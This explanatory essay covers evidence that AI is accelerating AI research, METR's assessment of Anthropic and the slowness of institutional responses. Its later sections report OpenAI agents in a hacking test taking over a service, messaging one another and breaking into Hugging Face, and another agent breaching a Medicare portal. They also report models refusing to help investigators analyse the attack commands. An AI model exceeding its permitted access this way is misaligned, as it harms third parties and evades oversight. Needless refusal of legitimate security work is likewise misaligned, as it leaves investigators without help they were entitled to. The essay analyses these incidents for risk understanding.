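Requests that nobody could complete would especially lower the 80 per cent length, because they fail however short they are. If one request in ten were impossible, agents would have completed 51 and 39 per cent of the others in October, and the implied 80 per cent length would be 26 minutes instead of 16. That change is large in relative terms but tiny compared with the nine hours in the benchmark extrapolation, which fits Naam's statement that such adjustments don't change his conclusions much.

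The success rate an agent needs depends on how serious a failure would be. Someone who must use its work without checking it needs a rate of 80 per cent or far more, but someone who can check the result quickly may benefit even if the rate is much lower. Under GDPval's retry formula, a six-hour task with a 35 per cent success rate is worth delegating if each attempt and its review together take less than about two hours, provided that failing once doesn't make the next attempt more likely to fail.

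OpenAI's staff seem to find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computing, to keep advanced coding agents for three months. In a separate internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer working with a model from 2024, Infobae reports. Both results are employees' answers to hypothetical questions about their own company's AI.

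### Developers' impressions and measured time

Developers have misjudged the benefit of AI before. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

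METR's Joel Becker watched many of the screen recordings to see whether the developers were using the tools badly. According to AI Engineer's account of his talk, their prompting was generally reasonable and sometimes better than his. Many had used language models before, though fewer knew Cursor, the code editor in the trial.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, reports that newer models appear to speed developers up materially rather than slow them down. But the experiment had also started to become less reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or held back particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk doing it without AI. The trial lost many of the tasks with the largest time savings, so METR thinks the real speedup was probably greater than the raw data suggested.

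Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. Someone who supervises four one-hour tasks at the same time does four hours' work in one hour, but each task still takes an hour. METR is changing the study design and trying other methods, including automatic analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

Faster coding also doesn't guarantee more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads showed no corresponding rise. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

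Some of that extra activity may have improved the software in ways that a count of releases misses. But Amdahl's law also predicts this pattern when AI speeds up coding but not decisions, reviews and testing. OpenAI's agents cause similar extra work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* explains that the agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. On the other hand, testing an experimental tool now takes OpenAI's researchers a day instead of several.

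### Adoption in the wider economy

In May 2025, when the best models could complete about half of the test tasks that take people around an hour, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asked why AI had not automated more short tasks. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write their own. Epoch thought part of the reason could be that people underuse AI.

Use has grown gradually since then. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, reaching half of all firms would take nearly five more years, although adoption of a new technology often speeds up in the middle.

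Large companies are further ahead in using AI agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But only 37 per cent reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had not risen over the year.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They separate advances in AI methods from the later stages of building products, adopting them and reorganising work around them. Each stage has its own pace. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades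 too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and firms have to prove that a system is safe.

Newsroom America reports that Kapoor, responding to METR's update of 20 November, said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the shift to more creative evaluations, and also thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

People who expect short timelines can accept nearly all of this and still disagree about the date. An AI company can give an unreleased system to its own researchers without waiting for hospitals, banks or government departments to adopt it. Those researchers know the technology well, can choose their tools and have a strong reason to use them. If the milestone is automating AI research, most of the delays in the wider economy come after it.

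OpenAI's pace of adoption supports this reply. Its agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, 62 per cent more than in September. Very few other organisations could change how they work so fast, or buy computing at so close to cost.

Early access lets a laboratory skip the years other organisations need to adopt a model, but its researchers still have to deal with the model's unreliability. By October, adoption was no longer a serious obstacle at OpenAI, but the agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks whose outcome was clear. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that month that the company was seeing no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI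 was automating some components with people still involved.

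## How far AI is speeding up AI research

Within weeks of each other, Google concluded that AI was not yet speeding up its research as a whole, and METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both could be right, since the companies may differ. AI can also speed up programming without speeding up research much, and it can speed up research without starting a process that keeps getting faster by itself. A simple model helps distinguish these possibilities.

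### A model of the feedback loop

Let A stand for AI ability, and suppose that AI systems do all the research that improves it. The model has two parts, the amount of research that AI can do and the progress that each unit of research brings:

dA/dt = A^λ · A^(1−β).

The left side is how fast ability rises. The number λ (lambda) sets how much a gain in ability increases research. If λ is 1, doubling ability doubles the research, and if λ is 2, doubling ability quadruples it.

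The number β (beta) sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. When β is 1, the second factor always equals 1, so each unit of research adds the same amount to A, however large A is. As A grows, that amount becomes a smaller percentage of it. For A to keep growing at the same percentage rate, research has to rise in proportion to A, or faster if β is higher.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ability, A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ exceeds β, stays constant if the two are equal, and falls if λ is smaller, though ability itself keeps rising.

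Suppose that β is 1 and ability rises tenfold. Research must then also rise tenfold to keep the growth rate constant. If λ is 1.2, AI does about 16 times as much research, so the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.6. If λ is 0.7, AI does only five times as much research, so the growth rate halves. In the next table, both cases start at an ability of 1 and a growth rate of 100 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

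| Year | Ability, λ = 1.2 | Growth rate | Ability, λ = 0.7 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.1 | 125% | 2.4 | 77% |
| 2 | 13 | 167% | 4.8 | 63% |
| 3 | 98 | 250% | 8.5 | 53% |
| 4 | 3,125 | 500% | 14 | 45% |

In the accelerating case, A = (1 − 0.2t)^(−5), which becomes infinite in year five. No real quantity can become infinite, so some limit that the model omits would have to take effect first. The early years matter more for interpreting evidence. After one year, the two cases differ by less than a third, which noise in benchmarks could easily hide.

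The model also leaves out people and new chips. Suppose that these outside inputs multiply the research AI does, and that they grow at a steady rate n. If λ is below β, the growth of A settles at

g = n / (β − λ).

With no feedback, λ is 0 and the rate of progress is n/β. If β is 1, that rate is n, and raising λ to 0.5 doubles it to 2n. Feedback can therefore double the rate of progress without making it keep accelerating. Progress in that case still depends on hiring and buying chips, and it would slow down if those inputs stopped growing.

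A company whose pace has doubled could be in either situation. To tell which, it would need to know whether progress keeps speeding up when its outside inputs don't grow any faster.

### Chips and experiments

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Economists often combine two inputs in a Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies them after raising each to a power. If labour L and computing for experiments K matter equally,

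research = L^(1/2) · K^(1/2).

Four times the labour with the same chips then gives only twice the research. If AI labour grows as A^1.2 and the stock of chips stays fixed, research grows as A^0.6. Because 0.6 is below β, progress slows in the case where it previously accelerated. A company could offset this by buying chips quickly enough, or by getting more out of each experiment, as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal.

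If half of all research time goes on experiments that AI can neither shorten nor avoid, AI can at most double the speed of research, however much labour it provides (Amdahl's law). The Cobb–Douglas version has no such limit, but each further doubling requires four times as much labour.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the most detailed outside attempt to measure these quantities at a leading company. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and wrote a full report of about 100 pages.

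METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how much computing went into training, headcounts, internal surveys and figures for spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and its unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access to models and free tokens.

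The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a year brings about 23 months of progress at the earlier rate, with an interval of 18 to 34 months.

Much of the case depends on models the public can't use. The assessment covered three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the document of test results that accompanied the model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

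| Reading of the evidence | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's results under other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

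The third and fourth rows come from Lorica's summary. At the low end, 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. The range in the last row is a judgement by METR's staff, not a statistical interval, and is based partly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version. Staff disagreed, but most of those on the project settled on a factor of about two for well-specified tasks, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

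METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and much past progress came from more computing power. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so it may exaggerate progress on work that is harder to define. The earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again very recently, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

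### Whether the whole line got steeper

A single large jump in scores can look like a faster trend. Anthropic's scores jumped with Mythos, a new family of models larger than its Opus models. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong commenter redraws METR's graph to test whether such a jump explains the apparent speedup. A jump alone does not fit the data, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well.

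The two readings lead to similar forecasts. The new trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. Growth at 1.63 times the old rate would be about 25 points a year. The jump matters more for explaining the progress than for forecasting it, because a company can produce a jump by deciding to train a bigger model. Anthropic attributed the gains in Mythos to human work but didn't share the details.

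*nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises a more serious challenge. The leading ECI score began rising faster in 2024, as reasoning models arrived. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's show no such change that year. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in the public scores alone.

On this account, each company sped up once, rather than the industry's frontier doubling its pace twice. Nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because the agents then were not good enough, so a company can evidently double its pace without much help from AI.

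METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and AI became the main cause later. But if the new pace has been roughly steady since October 2025, this view requires a coincidence in which the other causes faded about as fast as AI's help grew. That could easily happen, since the gains from a new training method may run out just as better agents become available. The public scores fit both this explanation and one in which the new method is still the main cause.

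### The share that METR credits to AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, meaning the speed added to the earlier pace. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, AI contributes 80 per cent of the increase, and progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. In that case, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2).

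The same calculation gives 1.2 if the true acceleration is 1.3, and 2.1 if it is 3. All these results assume the 80 per cent figure is right, but METR considers it very uncertain.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computing power every year, which still drives a good part of its progress, but that growth had not sped up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

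This process of elimination is no more reliable than the evidence behind each step, most of which Anthropic redacted. METR says the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. It accepts that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Evidence from OpenAI makes it look less certain that AI is speeding up AI research generally. OpenAI's researchers now use agents heavily, yet its version of the capabilities index has kept rising at close to the industry's earlier pace. If heavy use of agents were enough to double progress, one might expect a steeper rise. But most of that use is recent, and research done with agents may not affect scores until later models. Anthropic's internal models may also be better at research than OpenAI's.

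### Why staff can feel 12 times as productive

Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by as much.

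One good reason to doubt such estimates is that the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

Even an accurate report of how much faster people work may overstate the gain in value. In METR's May survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. People with a fast assistant take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and those tasks are usually worth less. For example, someone who makes ten charts instead of one may learn little from the extra nine.

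One way to make "12 times as productive" precise is to ask what a company would accept in exchange for giving up its AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* does this for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. By its definition, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have no AI and have every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings and at thinking as well as at coding. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely at the time, and said it would radically shorten its timelines if it came to believe there was one.

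Even if 12 is correct on this strict definition, progress would not be 12 times as fast, because labour is only one input to research and research is only one input to progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubled pace and works backwards through both steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

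AI models improve partly because they are trained with more computing power and partly because better methods get more out of the same computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate while the overall pace of progress doubles, methods have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

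Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula above, if the number of experiments doesn't increase, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods. A gain of 2 to 3 times in methods therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic has been using up the easier ones faster for months, while its human workforce has grown at about the old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour just to maintain the new pace. This brings the estimate to perhaps 10 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the 12 times that staff report.

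The calculation can also start from the 12, whose square root is about 3.5, so methods would improve about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra's figures imply that better methods normally provide between half and two-thirds of progress. If they provide half, and the other half continues at its old pace, the overall pace is 0.5 + (0.5 × 3.5), or about 2.2 times the old one. If they provide two-thirds, it is about 2.6 times. Harder ideas would lower the pace further.

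The match with METR's figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the result depends heavily on the square root. The next table shows the result for different weights of labour in the formula, with everything else kept the same.

| Weight of labour in research | Faster improvement in methods | Faster progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3.5 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |
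| 0.7 | 5.7 times | 3.3 to 4.1 times |

Nobody knows the right weight, so a 12-fold gain in labour is compatible with almost any acceleration METR considers plausible, and with some that it doesn't. The table does show that such a gain would not make AI improve 12 times as fast, which is how some people read the polls. Even if research depended on labour alone, methods would improve 12 times as fast but overall progress would be only 6.5 to 8.3 times as fast, because training computing would grow no faster than before.

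Cotra pictures a tenfold gain as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a more demanding standard than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such a gain through hiring, however many people it hired.

### Counting code and counting tasks

Records of work avoid some of the problems with surveys. Kwa (2026), a researcher's note hosted by METR, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output.

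Under a Cobb–Douglas formula, an eightfold rise in code can double a researcher's output, even though coding is only part of the job. This happens if coding has a weight of one third, the rest of the work has a weight of two thirds, and the amount of other work stays the same, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If coding has a weight of one half, output rises by a factor of 2.8.

The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful now as it was before 2025, and that code has not become more verbose. If half of the additional code were padding or of little use, useful code would have risen only about fourfold, and the one-third case would give 1.6. Kwa stresses that the assumptions and the conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

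In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which tries to measure how much of its research AI directs. By this measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so it is unclear how far people would agree with them.

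The speedup cannot be calculated from the share of work that AI leads alone. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, the whole would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast, by Amdahl's law. For research to go twice as fast, most of the speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74 per cent. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

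The 1.35 calculation treats all work as equally important. An AI system that led only the slowest part of a project might bring the finishing date forward much more than one that led routine side projects, which might not change the date at all. The index would rise equally in both cases if the amounts of work were the same.

OpenAI measures progress against named goals. It announced a "research intern" in September, and its next goal, set for March 2028, is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The company says it is "making strong progress". Neither goal is measured in a unit that can be compared with METR's doubling.

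When people judge complete pieces of research, AI does worse than these internal measures might suggest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

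Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic's internal models are stronger than Opus 4.8. The result is also compatible with a large speedup, because a researcher who would reject an agent's finished paper can still use the agent to write code, run experiments and test an idea the same day. But these agents couldn't tell a good result from a bad one, which they would need to do for a feedback loop to run without people.

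### Whether the acceleration will continue

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in methods, data, or computing for training or experiments over the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk of even faster progress. But it is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

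In the feedback model, acceleration requires λ to exceed β. An absence of bottlenecks means that λ has not suddenly dropped, but does not guarantee that it exceeds β. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines the question one stage of the feedback loop at a time: better models provide more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models.

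Davidson raised his estimate for the first of these the most, because a moderate rise in index scores had come with a large rise in labour. He only slightly changed his estimate of how labour affects total effort. Progress has already roughly doubled without reaching a limit on computing, which rules out the strictest views of such a limit, including some that he has seen economists endorse. A limit could still take effect somewhat later, which he had always thought was the most plausible version.

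He also raises the possibility that some improved methods work only at larger scales of training. Researchers with a fixed amount of computing could then use up the methods that suit their scale and find few more until they could train something bigger. This slowdown would not show up as a shortage of chips for experiments. METR's statement about bottlenecks counts against such a slowdown in the coming year.

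Davidson also argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI is the cause must think that ordinary research effort now brings more progress than before, perhaps because of reinforcement learning. That should raise their estimate of what AI would achieve once it did the research. But the two explanations need not be equally worrying, since a new training method may give a boost that later fades. Davidson became much more confident that AI research will be automated soon and moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow, though he considers an explosion far from inevitable.

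The public evidence fits a λ between zero and β at least as well as a λ above β. Partial feedback would produce a doubled and roughly steady pace if the supply of people and chips kept growing as before. The claim that the loop already sustains itself needs evidence that the pace is still rising. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased recently, but gives no figures that outsiders can check.

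### Anthropic's own threshold

Some of Anthropic's safety plans depend on whether the acceleration has reached a factor of two. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to risks, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches it when capabilities advance, or the company expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs. Rodriguez reports that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

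Anthropic had assessed its position earlier, in a February risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report cited a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

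Anthropic's public risk report in August described a marked speedup from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

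The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. With an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, a company can truthfully say it has no proof that it has reached the threshold, though it has no proof that it is below it either. A single-number threshold works as an early warning only if the company also decides in advance how much doubt about being below it should trigger the warning.

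In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

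Anthropic has since moved closer to that position, saying in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it. On METR's central figures, AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is less than double. But under the wording Cotra quotes, the threshold is met if progress as a whole has doubled and AI plausibly explains the doubling, which is easier to satisfy.

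Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the day METR published. He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up the company's research, although it is hard to say by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and that revealing them would show other developers how to go faster, adding to the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods, but it is less convincing for aggregate results, such as AI's estimated share of the acceleration in each quarter. Publishing those would help outsiders judge the trend without showing rivals much about how to copy it.

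He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy and its new security measures. If METR is right about the models of 15 July, Anthropic may have crossed its early warning threshold nearly four months before he wrote.

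## How fast people and institutions respond

Anthropic's private estimate of its speedup was already just under two in August, but METR's account of that estimate reached the public only in November. An organisation can lose time like this at three stages. It has to notice that something has happened, decide what to do, and carry out the decision:

response time = noticing + deciding + carrying out.

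If a company takes an hour to notice an intrusion and a month to decide whom to tell, Amdahl's law implies that a better alarm can shorten its response by at most an hour.

AI can outpace human response when a single event ends before anyone can act, or when too many events happen at once for people to attend to them all.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

Computers outpaced people in financial markets long before language models became useful. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour, an event traders call the Flash Crash.

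Much of the May 6 flash crash happened in the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders absorbed the sales for nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. For another minute and a half, the high-frequency traders mostly traded with one another because too few longer-term investors were buying.

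According to the official findings, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, by 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further falls. During the halt, some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared. Prices stabilised when trading resumed. Slides presented later that month by the SEC (2010), the US share-market regulator, also place the start of the rebound at the halt.

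Five seconds is too short for most people to take in what has happened and place a considered order, so much of the change probably came from other programs. The halt didn't remove the original cause, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program ran until 2:51, by then into a rising market. Halting one market didn't protect the others either, since a second shortage of buyers hit individual shares at about the same time.

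The exchange could respond within seconds because software detected the fall and applied a rule fixed in advance. The human inquiry took far longer. Regulators published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash, according to the futures-market regulator (CFTC, 2010). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. The findings came soon enough to improve the rules for the next crash.

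A fixed rule can also be wrong for the situation. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second halt had worked well but warned that it might be too short if major news broke.

An exchange has advantages that most people dealing with AI lack. It controls the place where trading happens, software can easily monitor the price, and a five-second pause does very little harm. An AI company has similar control over its own computers, but nobody has it over the whole internet.

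### From first alert to attribution at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The dates below come from Hugging Face and from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
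| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected software service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI |
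| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and stops the test |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The monitoring tool picked up the agents' activity only a day after they took over the service. OpenAI later found that the takeover happened on 26 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Responders traced the activity to the right test but judged that it could continue.

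On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that the agents had gained administrator control of the service, and shut the service down the same day. The leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand that the agents had been passing messages to one another. On 17 July, after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The right explanation came 23 days after the first alert, and OpenAI contained the agents within hours of getting it. Most of the delay therefore came from understanding the alerts and deciding what to do about them, so a faster alarm would have helped little. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

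*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents took under 13 hours to get from a first foothold to full control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. An organisation that took two days to stop a similar attack would lose control of its systems long before then.

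The agents' advantage came more from their persistence and number than from quick individual actions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds up the daily totals to 17,613 actions, the first of them early on 9 July. Over about four and a half days, all the agents together averaged fewer than three actions a minute. A person can work at that pace for a while, but not for four days without sleep. Reading the log afterwards at ten seconds an action would take an investigator 49 hours.

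Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI helped to flag an attack, and that AI agents then reconstructed it in hours instead of the usual days. The work was unexpectedly delayed because the commercial models the company tried first refused to analyse the attackers' commands. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own computers, and it advises others to have one ready before an incident. It has also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

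### Eighty-eight days to close a Medicare portal

In a second case, the response took months. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June US time (19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the response through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. Services Australia runs Medicare. The table uses Australian dates.

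| Stage | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach in its records | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI checks the facts and emails the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Services Australia opens the email | 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

OpenAI's two stages account for about 94 per cent of the total. If the agency had acted the instant the email arrived, the portal would still have stayed open for 83 days after the breach. (12 August is the latest date for the discovery. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August.)

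The first delay was in detecting the breach. OpenAI found it only when it went back through billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that Services Australia might never have known about the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

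For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach and said nothing. It told ITPro that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Kwon has since disowned that approach, saying that it is better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

The email then went to a public address for reports of security flaws. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but its staff checked that inbox once a day, and the message waited almost 36 hours. They didn't begin testing whether the flaw was real until after the weekend. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the flaw on 19 September, nine days after the email and four days after the portal went offline.

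Officials rated the incident as low-impact and found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal records. The same offices might well have handled a more serious breach faster. But none of the delays in the table were caused by how fast the agent worked, and eighty-eight days would have been too slow a response to a human intruder as well.

### Attacks that take minutes

The most direct race between AI and people is over flaws in software. When a program's maker issues a correction, or patch, users try to install it before an attacker exploits the flaw. Patching quickly helps, but only against flaws that defenders know about. In July OpenAI blocked the weak points it had found within two days and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had used a different flaw in the same software to get onto the internet.

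In November the Swiss cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, reported the country's first confirmed cyberattacks carried out with the help of AI agents. Its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026) said on 24 November that every such attack known to the agency had succeeded. Two days later the count was five attacks, four of them successful, according to CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says*. Three had targeted operators of critical infrastructure. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии* (2026) adds that two of those three succeeded without causing serious disruption, and that Italy's response team had seen agents get into large numbers of systems within a few hours.

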